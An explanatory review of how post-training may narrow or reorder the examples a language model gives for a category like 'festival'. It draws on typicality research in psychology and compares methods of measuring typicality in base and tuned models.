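# How post-training changes which examples a language model treats as typical of a category

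## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that takes in some text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers build chatbots such as ChatGPT by first training a model to predict text, much of it from the web, and then training it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The further training changes the tone and form of the output. It may also change which example the model gives when many would be correct.

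Suppose a researcher gives a model the request "Name a festival" a thousand times after pretraining, and another thousand times after post-training. Each run starts fresh and yields one festival, so the researcher ends up with two tallies. Both could include Christmas, Diwali, Holi, Eid al-Fitr, Carnival and Oktoberfest. The counts may drop more steeply after the top answer in one tally than in the other. The top answers may also differ, and a researcher who compares only the steepness will miss that.

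### Base models and tuned models

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, so it continues a passage rather than answering a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares a base model with one that has had further training, giving both the unfinished line "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and other fragments of web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, the model with further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

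Given only "Name a festival", a base model could therefore write more quiz questions instead of naming a festival. One way to avoid this is to write the prompt as a question followed by an empty answer. Even then, Parikh (2026) points out in *The One-Word Census* that part of any gap between a base model and its post-trained version comes from the latter having learned to answer at all.

Post-training is all the training done after the base model, and a tuned model is one that has been through some or all of it. Post-training has three main methods.

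Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Developers collect requests and pair each with a good response, and the model learns to predict those responses piece by piece, as it earlier learned to predict web pages. If the collection pairs "Name a festival" with "Diwali", Diwali becomes a more probable answer.

Preference tuning uses comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict those picks, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Lambert stresses that preference tuning evaluates each response as a whole and pushes the model away from rejected responses, whereas SFT only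 trains it to imitate example text.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a newer form of reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule replaces the reward model and checks the model's answer. This suits arithmetic and code. No such rule can rank Holi above Diwali, so any effect on how the model ranks festivals would presumably be a side effect of training on something else.

Most companies publish only the finished model, which makes it hard to tell what each stage of training did. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which has released the base model, the models from later stages and the training data. Anyone can give the same prompt to the model from each stage and compare the responses. However, late in base training, the team deliberately added instructions and worked reasoning to the data to prepare the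 model for the later stages. The base model has already seen some of the kind of material used in post-training, so comparing it with the tuned model may underestimate the effect of post-training.

### Categories, exemplars and typicality

The remaining vocabulary comes from psychology. A category is the set of things a word covers, and an exemplar is a member of that set, as Diwali is of "festival" and rice is of "food". Some exemplars strike people as better examples than others. Most English speakers would call a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, though both are birds. This difference is one of typicality, which *Modeling bilingual naming performance through laterally-connected SOMs* (2026) defines as how well a concept represents its category.

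"Typical" can describe how good an example people consider something to be or how readily it comes to mind. The two usually go together, but a person might agree that Hanukkah is a perfectly good example of a festival and still never name it when asked for one. Production frequency measures the second sense. It is the share of people, or of a model's samples, that name a given exemplar. The two tallies in the festival experiment are tables of production frequencies.

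A prototype is a summary of what a category's members are like, which people could compare with a particular example. For birds it might include feathers, small size, flight and song, most of which a penguin lacks. Psychologists disagree about whether people really carry such summaries in their heads. The term is useful here either way, though prototypes vary by place, and people in Lagos, Lima and Leeds will think of different festivals.

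### Narrowing and displacement

Under the narrowing hypothesis, post-training makes a model name the base model's most frequent examples more often and the rest less often, but their ranking stays the same. Under the displacement hypothesis, post-training changes the ranking.

An example without computers shows why they are separate. A woman who knows her town well recommends places for dinner. Out of every ten friends who ask, she sends five to the curry house, three to the pizzeria and two to the noodle bar. Then she takes a job at a hotel reception desk, where strangers ask her the same thing. Her recommendations could change in several ways:

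| | To friends | Narrowing only | Displacement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry house | 5 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Pizzeria | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Noodle bar | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Under narrowing alone, she has the same favourite as before but has become more predictable. Displacement alone leaves her choices as varied as before, still split five, three and two, but moves the curry house from first place to last, so a measure of variety would not detect the change.

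Narrowing alone removes the noodle bar, without changing its rank, because it was last to begin with. So a festival's absence from a tuned model's answers is weak evidence that it has been displaced. Interpreting the absence requires knowing where the festival ranked in the base model. If it was near the bottom, narrowing would be enough to remove it. If it was near the top and a festival from lower down has overtaken it, narrowing cannot be the explanation.

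### Why tuning might favour inoffensive examples

The receptionist might well start recommending the pizzeria, because she doesn't know who likes spice, nobody complains about pizza, and a complaint is worse for her than a dull evening is for the guest. Language models may similarly come to favor examples that few people object to, and preference tuning is a possible cause.

When a rater compares two correct answers to "Name a festival", the choice may depend on which answer is more familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term typicality bias for people's tendency to prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers. According to the paper, this bias makes the base model's most likely answers even more likely, an effect called narrowing here.

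But raters might also choose the more comfortable example. Lambert recounts that making models both helpful and harmless was an early and popular use of RLHF. A rater who is thinking about harmlessness, or who just wants an answer any customer could accept, may pick a lantern festival over one that involves running with bulls, slaughtering an animal or public mourning, even if more people observe the other festival. The same rater may pick pizza over blood sausage, and two married parents with two children over a household with one husband and two wives. If enough comparisons went that way, some rarer exemplars would come to rank above more common ones.

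A change in the order of exemplars doesn't by itself show that post-training favours inoffensive ones. If most of the post-training raters came from the United States, Thanksgiving could move up simply because they know it well. A test also needs a separate judgement of which exemplars are inoffensive, meaning that independent raters from the language community consider them unlikely to offend. These raters must come from that community because what offends people varies between communities. For example, a beef stew that is an ordinary dinner in Texas can offend people in much of India.

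There is also some reason for doubt, because at least one large developer's published rules do not call for blandness. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of one version, encourages thoughtful answers to culturally sensitive questions and treats no idea as inherently off limits, so long as the model does no significant harm. But this rule governs requests that are visibly sensitive, and "name a festival" does not look sensitive. If tuning does favour the inoffensive answer there, the effect is probably unintended.

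Whether post-training shifts a model toward bland examples matters most to people whose own ordinary examples are different. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 people in India and the United States write short pieces on subjects such as their favourite food and festival. Some of them wrote with inline suggestions from GPT-4o, a tuned model from OpenAI. The first festival it suggested to the Indian writers was always Christmas, and the first food was always pizza or sushi. Writers who wanted Diwali or biryani had to type past the suggestion, and many did. The groups were too small for Agarwal and colleagues to conclude that the suggestions had changed anyone's choice of subject. Still, users of such writing aids cannot tell the model where they live or what they eat, so its default example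 matters more than it would in a conversation.

Agarwal and colleagues did not test a base model. Christmas may have come first because English-language web pages mention it so often, in which case the base model would also put it first and post-training would at most have strengthened that preference. Or post-training may have moved it up. The Indian writer's complaint is the same in either case, but a developer would need a different fix for each.

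### Where the question came from

The first reports of repetitive output from tuned models called it "mode collapse", a term from image generation. A generative adversarial network pairs a generator, which makes images out of random numbers, with a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) uses "mode collapse" for a generator that turns many different inputs into the same output. Complete collapse was rare, but partial collapse was common. A generator might make many images with the same colours, or several views of the same dog. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, and *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) traces the name to generators that cover only a few of the peaks in their data. The original term does not imply that the tallest peak survives. In the tutorial's toy example, the generator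 covers one peak at a time and moves from each to the next.

In 2022 a post on an AI alignment forum applied the phrase to language models, and Parikh credits it with the earliest account of the effect in tuned models. The post compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with the tuned text-davinci-002. When prompted for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean toward 42. The tuned model leaned heavily toward 97, and its ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's. That looks like displacement as well as narrowing, but the comparison is weak evidence because davinci was probably not the model from which OpenAI had made text-davinci-002.

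*Mysteries of mode collapse* wrongly attributed mode collapse in text-davinci-002 to RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explained that OpenAI had trained that model with FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples, and had used RLHF for a later model, text-davinci-003. A further reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found that mode collapse was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models. The argument over which training stage is responsible began with this exchange.

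The reply also defined mode collapse as a large rise in a model's confidence together with a fall in entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. This made mode collapse measurable. But entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which answer holds which share, so it doesn't change when the receptionist swaps curry for pizza. The definition therefore covers narrowing but not displacement.

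By 2024 academic papers were using the phrase "mode collapse" in their titles. One was *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024), which deals with the narrowing range of authorial voices in generated stories. Researchers had already given language models experiments from psychology, often to see whether a model could stand in for human participants. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) used this approach to study the effect of tuning, with two experiments that psychologists had already run on people. In one, each participant picks the colour that goes best with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", and does it twice, so that the experimenters can compare the variation in one person's answers with the variation between people. In the other, participants judge whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and the pattern of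 answers indicates how many distinct concepts of "finch" the participants hold.

Murthy and colleagues ran both tasks on five pairs of models, each with a "non-aligned" and an "aligned" version. Only one of the non-aligned models was a base model. The other four had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so those pairs show only the effect of preference tuning. The terms "aligned" and "non-aligned" are often used without making this distinction, so readers have to check which two training stages each study compares.

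Parikh's census comes closest to the festival experiment. It uses the psychologists' oldest and simplest task, naming a member of a category, and gives 105 models 96 requests for a one-word answer ("Name a tree"), eight times each. For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the answers with norms from psychology, which record how many people named each exemplar first. The categories include "holiday" and "food" but not "festival" or "family".

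## What makes an example typical for people

Parikh compared language models with naming norms, which psychologists gather by asking people to list members of a category within a time limit. In another classic task, people rate how good an example each member on a list is. Psychologists have used both tasks to work out why some examples seem better than others. One reason is that people favour examples close to what a member of the category ought to be.

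### The naming and rating tasks

Battig and Montague published a widely used set of naming norms in 1969, covering 56 categories. Students had 30 seconds per category to write down as many members as they could. Battig and Montague counted how many students listed each member and how many put it first. The first-place count more closely matches asking a model for one festival, because each person contributes a single answer and the shares add up to 100%. In the overall count, a student can list both "robin" and "eagle", so a high share for one member doesn't limit the shares of the others.

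The rating task comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who in 1973 had people rate six members of each of eight categories. For the larger set of ratings in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she looked for categories of concrete things that are common in written English. She found 17 and kept ten: fruit, bird, vehicle, vegetable, sport, tool, toy, furniture, weapon and clothing. She left out "food" because it cuts across too many other categories, and "relative" because no picture can represent it unambiguously. The ten don't include festivals either.

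Rosch took 50 to 60 members of each category, mostly ones that Battig and Montague's students had named often, and had 209 students rate them from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one, or not a member at all). Rosch explained in the instructions that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese less so, and that this has nothing to do with which dog someone likes more or would prefer to own.

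The students agreed closely. When Rosch split them at random into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category (1 would be perfect agreement). The ratings of students from the west and east coasts of the United States correlated at 0.92 or higher. But all the students were native English speakers taking psychology classes, so their agreement is weak evidence about people elsewhere. Researchers in other countries have since collected their own ratings.

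People can rate an item as atypical and still count it as a member of the category. Hampton (1998) gives the example of a grandmother in *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories*. A woman is a grandmother if one of her children has a child, but whether she is a typical one depends on white hair, a rocking chair and home-baked cookies. Hampton also found that unfamiliarity affects typicality ratings in ways that category membership does not explain. A rater who has barely heard of Holi may rate it as less typical for that reason alone.

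Exemplars that many people name also tend to get good ratings. Researchers compared the two measures in eight categories and found a positive correlation in all of them. However, people also named an exemplar somewhat more often if its name was a common word, and word frequency had no such relationship with the ratings. A tally of named festivals therefore partly reflects how often people use each festival's name. This effect could matter even more for a program that learns from text.

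### What typicality predicts

Typicality ratings are of interest because they also predict behavior. In Rosch's 1973 study, they predicted how quickly people could confirm a sentence of the form "A robin is a bird". People take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird, even though they know it is.

Typicality is also related to the order in which people name things. When people list animals, they tend to name them in runs, such as several pets followed by several jungle animals. In *Typicality gradients in the category fluency task*, Koenen, Hayden and colleagues (2022) found that the more typical animals came earlier within a run. They estimated typicality from computer models of word meaning, so their result depends on how well those models match human judgement.

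People also learn typical examples more easily and generalise further from them. They are more likely to conclude that other birds have a disease when told that robins have it than when told that penguins do. How easily examples come to mind also influences what people invent. When people drew animals for an imaginary planet, they relied most on the Earth animals that other people listed most readily.

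Rosch also tested how a category name affects the way people process examples. Participants decided as fast as they could whether two words or two pictures matched, and were sometimes given the category name two seconds beforehand. In her earlier work with colours, hearing the name first had sped up matching for good examples of the colour and slowed it for poor ones. She found a very similar pattern for identical pairs of everyday objects. The word "fruit" apparently prepares people for an apple more than for an olive.

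### Shared features

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, proposed that the most typical members of a category are those that share the most features with its other members. On this account, an apple is a more typical fruit than an olive because it has more in common with other fruits. They had 400 students list attributes for 20 members of each of six categories. Twenty students described each item, with 90 seconds per item. Two judges then removed plainly false attributes and added ones that the students had overlooked for some items.

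Rosch and Mervis then gave each attribute a weight equal to the number of items that had it, and added up the weights of an item's attributes. A made-up category of three birds shows how the scoring works:

| | Feathers | Flies | Sings | Hunts | Swims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 3 | 2 | 1 | | | 6 |
| Eagle | 3 | 2 | | 1 | | 6 |
| Penguin | 3 | | | | 1 | 4 |

All three have feathers, so feathers add 3 to each score. Only the penguin swims, so swimming adds just 1 to its score.

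In the real categories, the ranking by this score was close to the ranking by typicality, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Typical items were also less likely to belong to another category.

In Rosch and Mervis's study, four of the six categories had only one attribute common to all 20 members, and the other two had none. Yet the five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure a category has a common core because they are thinking of its most typical members, which do have one.

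A correlation in natural categories doesn't show whether shared features cause typicality, so Rosch and Mervis also made up categories of letter strings and controlled how much the strings overlapped. The strings with more overlap were easier to learn, and people recognised them faster and rated them as more typical.

### Prototypes or remembered members

Two theories could explain these results. According to prototype theory, people judge an item by its similarity to the category's prototype. Hampton stresses that this summary is an abstraction and not the most typical member, so the prototype of a bird is not a robin. According to exemplar theory, people store the members they know and judge an item by its total similarity to all of them. If s(i, j) stands for the similarity between items i and j, and P for the prototype, the theories are:

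- Prototype: typicality of i = s(i, P)
- Exemplar: typicality of i = the sum of s(i, j) over every stored member j

Rosch and Mervis's correlations cannot distinguish exemplar theory from prototype theory, as the example of the robin, eagle and penguin shows. In exemplar theory, people compare the penguin with each bird in turn. It shares one attribute with the robin, one with the eagle and two with itself, for a total of 4. In prototype theory, they compare it with a summary that weights each attribute by the number of birds that have it, so feathers count for 3, flight for 2 and everything else for 1. The penguin has feathers and swims, so its total is also 4. The two methods always agree if similarity is just a count of shared attributes, because both add up the same table, one by bird and the other by attribute.

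Prototype and exemplar models predict different typicality ratings if similarity falls off steeply with distance, as it does in most exemplar models. A few close neighbours can then outweigh many distant ones. Several other swimming birds would make a penguin more typical in an exemplar model, even if all of them were far from the average bird. In 2008 researchers fitted one model of each kind to typicality ratings for 12 natural categories. The exemplar model did better on both average and individual ratings. Voorspoels, Storms and Vanpaemel (2012) extended the approach to combinations of concepts and found that five to ten stored exemplars predicted typicality best, much as in earlier work on simple concepts.

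This is fairly good evidence against a single summary for a broad category such as "vehicle". It is less clear what it shows about the mind in general. The "exemplars" in the 2008 test were kinds of thing, such as cars and buses, and a person's idea of a car could itself be a summary of many cars. A prototype theory with a richer summary might also do better than the simple version did in that test. Rosch's later essay *Principles of Categorization* (1978) says explicitly that it does not offer a model of how people process categories. Typicality ratings and naming tallies describe people's responses, and more than one kind of stored knowledge could produce them.

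### Frequency and ideals

Shared features are not the only candidate explanation. In 1985 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou compared three:

- Central tendency is how similar an item is to the other members, roughly what Rosch and Mervis measured.
- Frequency of instantiation is how often people come across the item as a member of the category.
- An ideal is a quality that members ought to have, given what the category is for.

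Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, describe how Barsalou measured ideals. He gave each category a goal and had participants rate how well each item met it. For clothing, they rated how necessary it is to wear the item. He then checked how well these ratings, how common the item was, and how many features it shared with others in the category each predicted ratings of how good an example it was. The three measures overlap, since a common item often shares many features with others, so he also tested each one with the other two held constant.

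For ordinary categories such as clothing, similarity to other members mattered most for typicality, but ideals also had an effect. For goal-derived categories, which people put together for a purpose, such as "things to eat on a diet", ideals and frequency predicted typicality, and similarity to other members had hardly any effect of its own. An ideal can lie at the edge of a category, where there are few members. For example, the ideal diet food has no calories, but the average one has some.

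Festivals may fall in between. Many share features such as music, special food and a day off work, but people also hold them for a purpose. Someone who thinks the purpose is enjoyment will consider a carnival a better example of a festival than a day of fasting, no matter how many people fast.

### Average and ideal examples

In real categories it's hard to separate the average from the ideal, since things are often common because people like them. Bear and Knobe avoided this problem by describing six fictional members of each of eight categories, varying independently how average and how ideal they were. One high-school teacher, for example, basically knows her subject but is boring to listen to and not very fond of her job.

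The study had 542 participants, of whom 51 failed an attention check. Each person judged one member of each category on a scale from 1 to 7. Some rated how average it was, others how ideal, and others how good, "paradigmatic" or "prototypical" an example it was. Bear and Knobe combined the last three into one typicality score. They then estimated how much that score rose with each extra point of averageness or idealness:

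| Category | Per point of average | Per point of ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| High-school teacher | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Dog | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Vacation | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Hospital | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Stereo speakers | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Car | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Salad | 0.46 | 0.64 |

Across all eight, the figures were 0.52 and 0.39. Averageness alone accounted for 50% of the variation in typicality, and adding idealness raised this to 87%. For salads and vacations, the ideal mattered more than the average. Participants judged a grandmother who likes baking and loves her grandchildren, but sometimes gets grumpy and wants to be alone, to be the most average. Yet they rated a sweet-natured grandmother who knits and tells stories as more typical.

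The word "good" probably explains part of the effect, since people who hear "good example of a salad" could be thinking of a good salad. It is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because ratings for "paradigmatic" and "prototypical" correlated with those for "good" closely enough to justify combining them.

Bear and Knobe found the same tendency in judgements of what is normal. Their participants estimated that people watch 4 hours of television a day on average, put the ideal at 2.3 hours, and called about 3 hours normal. For 14 of 20 such quantities, the amount they called normal fell between the average and the ideal. Among the exceptions was waiting for a doctor, where participants considered a slightly longer wait than average normal, though their ideal wait was much shorter.

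To test for cause and effect, Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar". Participants saw 100 stagnars of different lengths for a second each, with a grade for how well each one worked for hunting. The experimenters varied both the average length and the ideal length, meaning the one with the best grade. Both affected the length participants chose when they adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar. Other participants were asked to show an average stagnar, and their answers did not shift toward the ideal, so the grades had evidently not just distorted people's memory of the lengths.

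### What comes to mind first

Those experiments concern judgements, whereas a request to name a festival calls for whatever comes to mind. Bear, Bensinger and colleagues studied this in *What Comes to Mind* (2018, followed by a journal article in 2020). They gave people 20 of 40 everyday quantities, such as hours of television in a day, and told them to enter the first number they thought of, within five seconds if possible. Other people estimated the average or the ideal. For 26 of the 40 quantities, the typical first answer fell between the two. The average influenced first answers much more than the ideal did, with a weight of 0.77 against 0.18.

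A second experiment used an invented hobby called "flubbing". Participants saw how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed in the past week, with a health grade for each amount. Half had read that flubbing is good for you, and half that too much of it is dangerous. Then, without warning, they had to give the first number of minutes that came to mind. The answers averaged 60 minutes among those who had read that flubbing is good for you and 34 among the rest. The two groups' estimates of the average differed much less, at 49 and 41.

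Bear and colleagues compared two models of how frequency and goodness might combine. In the additive model, an amount can come to mind because it is common or good, whereas in the multiplicative model it generally has to be both. The multiplicative model fitted the answers far better, even though the additive model had two more adjustable parameters.

Multiplication can change which example comes first. Suppose a parent thinks of something for a child's lunchbox, and the shares and goodness scores are as follows (the figures are invented):

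| | Share of lunchboxes | Goodness | Product | Share of first thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisps | 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 | 19% |
| Sandwich | 30% | 0.8 | 0.24 | 46% |
| Carrot sticks | 20% | 0.9 | 0.18 | 35% |

In the parent's answers, crisps drop from first place to last and the sandwich takes first place, though it is neither the most common item nor the best. These answers show displacement relative to what is actually in lunchboxes, even though the parent has had no training with preference comparisons.

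Bear and colleagues tested whether any extra information about the amounts would have swayed people by telling some participants the altitude at which each person flubbed instead of how healthy the amount was. First thoughts averaged 41 minutes with altitudes and 35 with health information. The difference was in the expected direction but only just statistically significant.

Young children's first thoughts already lean toward what is good. In *The development of the "first thing that comes to mind"* (Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz, 2025), children used a slider to show either the first object that came to mind or a random one. Among four- and five-year-olds, first thoughts averaged 68 when high values were good and 23 when low values were good (*Supplementary tables*). Random picks differed much less, averaging 65 and 45.

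How good an example is may matter less for categories than for quantities. Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind* (2023) covers research by Tracey Mills and colleagues, who found that an item's relevance to the category can outweigh its value. Minutes of flubbing also lie on a single scale, unlike festivals. People leaning toward ideal festivals too is a reasonable guess, but these experiments did not test it.

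People wrote most of the text that base models learn from. If writers choose examples that are a little better than average, those examples will appear more often in the text, and a base model could lean toward the ideal before any tuning. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) repeats the human experiments on language models, but finding such a lean in a tuned model would not be enough to show that tuning caused it.

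An example can also be ideal to some people even if it offends others. Someone who runs with the bulls in Pamplona every July may consider the event exactly what a festival should be.

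## Measuring typicality in a base model and its tuned version

To find out what tuning changed, a researcher has to measure the base and tuned models in the same way. The psychologists' naming and rating tasks work on language models with some adjustment. A researcher can also look up the exact probability a model gives to the words of a sentence such as "A robin is a bird", which isn't possible with people. The three methods can give different results for the same model.

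### Repeated naming

In this method, the researcher sends the same request many times and counts the answers. The prompt for a tuned model could be "Name a festival. Reply with the name only." Each request starts a new conversation, since a model that can see its earlier answers may avoid repeating them. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (Liu, Janowicz and Karimi, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that asked chatbots for countries and continents in this way. The chatbots kept naming the same few places, such as Japan, and newer models did not always give more varied answers than older ones.

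Repeated naming measures production frequency directly, and it is the only one of the three methods that records the examples a user would get. It also works on models whose developers keep the probabilities private.

*Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* (2026) applied the naming task, which psychologists also call category production, to 11 language models and 297 geographic categories, producing a list of typical places for each category. The same prototypical places recurred across models, categories and sampling temperatures (settings that control how random the answers are). The study interprets this lack of variety as a sign that models, like people, treat some members of a category as better examples than others.

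That reading is plausible, but a model could also name a place often just because web pages mention it often. The agreement between models also doesn't show where their most frequent answers came from. Developers train on overlapping text and then use similar kinds of post-training, so either stage could have made the models alike.

Naming becomes harder to interpret when the answers aren't real members of the category. For *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers and eight models to list kinds of everyday things, such as dogs, firs and pasta. They looked up the models' answers in a large collection of Italian web text. On average, a third of the answers never appeared in it. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with 82% of its answers appearing in it, but it also invented trees by recombining the names of real ones, such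 as a "red California fir".

Any tally can miss rare answers. If a model names a festival once in a thousand answers, about nine in ten tallies of 100 answers will not include it, so its absence doesn't mean that the model can no longer name it.

### Numerical rating

In a rating task, the researcher supplies the exemplar and asks the model for a score: "On a scale from 1 (not at all typical) to 7 (extremely typical), how typical is Diwali of the category 'festival'?" This can measure the typicality of exemplars that the model would almost never name. For example, a tuned model might rate Hanukkah a 6 even if it never gives "Hanukkah" when asked to name a festival.

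Heyman and Heyman (2023), in *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, gave ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) a rating scale and a whole list of category members at once. They collected the ratings again a few days later to see how stable they were. For the English categories, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.84 on average, close to the 0.87 Barsalou found when he retested people after a day.

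In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small tuned model from OpenAI, about one exemplar at a time. They told it to answer as a 35-year-old living in a particular country, explained what typicality means, and averaged ten ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. These instructions may make the ratings more like people's, but they also make it harder to tell how the model would rate the exemplars without them.

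A researcher can average all the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gives it, instead of using the number the model writes. If a model gives 6 a probability of 60% and 7 a probability of 40%, the rating is 6.4. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) found that ratings estimated from probabilities generally matched people's ratings better than written ones did. This method is also more practical for base models, which may not write a number at all.

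The main weakness of rating is that a model's ratings can match people's even when the examples it names don't. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested models on the meaning of abstract concepts. When the models scored words on dimensions that the experimenters supplied, the best model's scores correlated with people's at about 0.76, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. When the models had to produce properties of a concept, they matched people much less well. Larger models did better at scoring but not at producing properties. If the same pattern holds for festivals, tuning could change which festivals a model names while its ratings stay much the same.

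### Sentence probabilities

In the third method, the researcher gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "A robin is a", and measures the probability that the next word is "bird". The researcher then does the same with "A penguin is a". If the probability is 20% for the robin sentence and 10% for the penguin sentence, the robin counts as more typical.

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, did this for 565 of Rosch's items and correlated the log probabilities with her ratings. They scored only the category word because the probability of the item's own name depends on things unrelated to typicality, such as how common the name is and how the model splits it into tokens. One of their models splits "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich", and "ich" is almost certain after "ostr", which inflates the score for the whole word.

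Misra and colleagues also tested whether models generalise more readily from typical members, as people do. They measured how probable "All birds can dax" became after "Robins can dax". The verb was invented so that the models could not rely on known facts. The models tended to repeat any phrase they had just seen. This repetition, together with the effect of the individual words regardless of order, accounted for 43% of the variation in the scores. After they corrected for both, the match with people's ratings was again modest.

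Sentence probabilities are useful for comparing a base model with its tuned version because both can process the same text without having to follow an instruction. Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Plausibility Estimates in Base and Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*, used them on three such pairs, with about 7 billion parameters per model. For example, a model should assign a higher probability to "The actor won the award" than to "The actor won the battle". Sentence probabilities identified the more plausible sentence more reliably than direct questions did. The tuned models scored about the same as the base models or slightly worse.

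However, this method answers a different question from the naming task. It measures how strongly an exemplar suggests its category, whereas naming measures how strongly the category suggests the exemplar. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(exemplar | category) ∝ p(category | exemplar) × p(exemplar)

Suppose "Hanukkah" suggests "festival" with a probability of 50% and "Christmas" does so with a probability of only 20%, since Christmas is also a holiday, a season and a kind of dinner. If the word "Christmas" is 50 times as common, Christmas is still 20 times as likely to be the answer to "Name a festival". (A real model's probabilities need not follow the rule exactly from one prompt to another.)

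Pedrotti and colleagues' results show that sentence probabilities and listed exemplars can give very different measures of how well a model matches people. For each category, they gave each model two sentences of the form "X is a type of Y", one with the exemplar people produced most readily and one with the exemplar they produced least readily. Llama 3.1 70B gave the first sentence the higher probability in 73% of the categories with few exemplars and 61% of those with many, where chance is 50%. But when the same model listed exemplars itself, only about a fifth of its top five were also in people's top five.

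### How closely models match people

Some researchers measure typicality inside the model instead. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with related meanings usually have similar lists. "Robin" counts as a more typical bird than "penguin" if its embedding is closer to the embedding of "bird", or to the average embedding of all the birds.

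An early study compared such embeddings with people's ratings in 16 categories and found an average correlation of 0.29. Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, tested newer ones on 27 categories. They measured typicality by how many of 250 people had named each exemplar within 30 seconds. The best model reached a correlation of 0.43, and GloVe, an old model, came within 0.01 of it. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items from classic studies, including Rosch's. Most correlations were below 0.2. Modern text generators such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen did worse than BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, which reached 0.38.

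| Study | Year | Method | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misra and colleagues | 2021 | Sentence probabilities | 0.24 to 0.41 |
| Heyman and Heyman | 2023 | Ratings | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Vemuri and colleagues | 2024 | Embeddings | 0.09 to 0.43 |
| Shani and colleagues | 2025 | Embeddings | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 2025 | Ratings | 0.69 |

All these figures are for English. Correlations near 0.40 were usual in studies up to 2024. The few exceptions included ChatGPT's ratings and a 2023 method that reached 0.55 using embeddings that vary with context. Much of the apparent progress since then in matching human judgments may reflect a change of method, because the high figures come from ratings and the low ones mostly from embeddings, whatever the year. The studies also used different categories and norms.

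Noise in the human data cannot explain the low figures. In *THINGSplus*, a set of typicality norms for 53 categories, people's ratings had an average reliability of 0.97. A high figure may be misleading if the model's training data included the published norms. Pedrotti and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting new data and keeping them private until they had tested the models.

Averages across categories also obscure large differences between them. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with younger adults' at 0.74 for vehicles but only 0.42 for birds, the standard example in this literature. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) found that sentence probabilities followed Rosch's ratings in nearly all her categories, but much more closely in some than in others. A good result for fruit or vehicles is therefore weak evidence about festivals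 or families, which none of these English-language studies covered.

Part of the match between models and people may come from simple word statistics. Misra and colleagues included a program that only counts sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia. It had the lowest correlation, but some of the smaller language models barely beat it.

The most recent work uses harder tasks, on which even new models often differ from people. *Hey, guess what* (2026) tested models on which everyday events are typical. Of 28 combinations of model and prompt, only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning had an agreement score above 0.4 for both typical and atypical events, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

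Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026), in *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared lists of animals from 82 people with lists from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. To make the models' lists more varied, they had the models answer as people with 30 different occupations. The human participants still listed a wider range of animals and moved between them in larger and less predictable steps.

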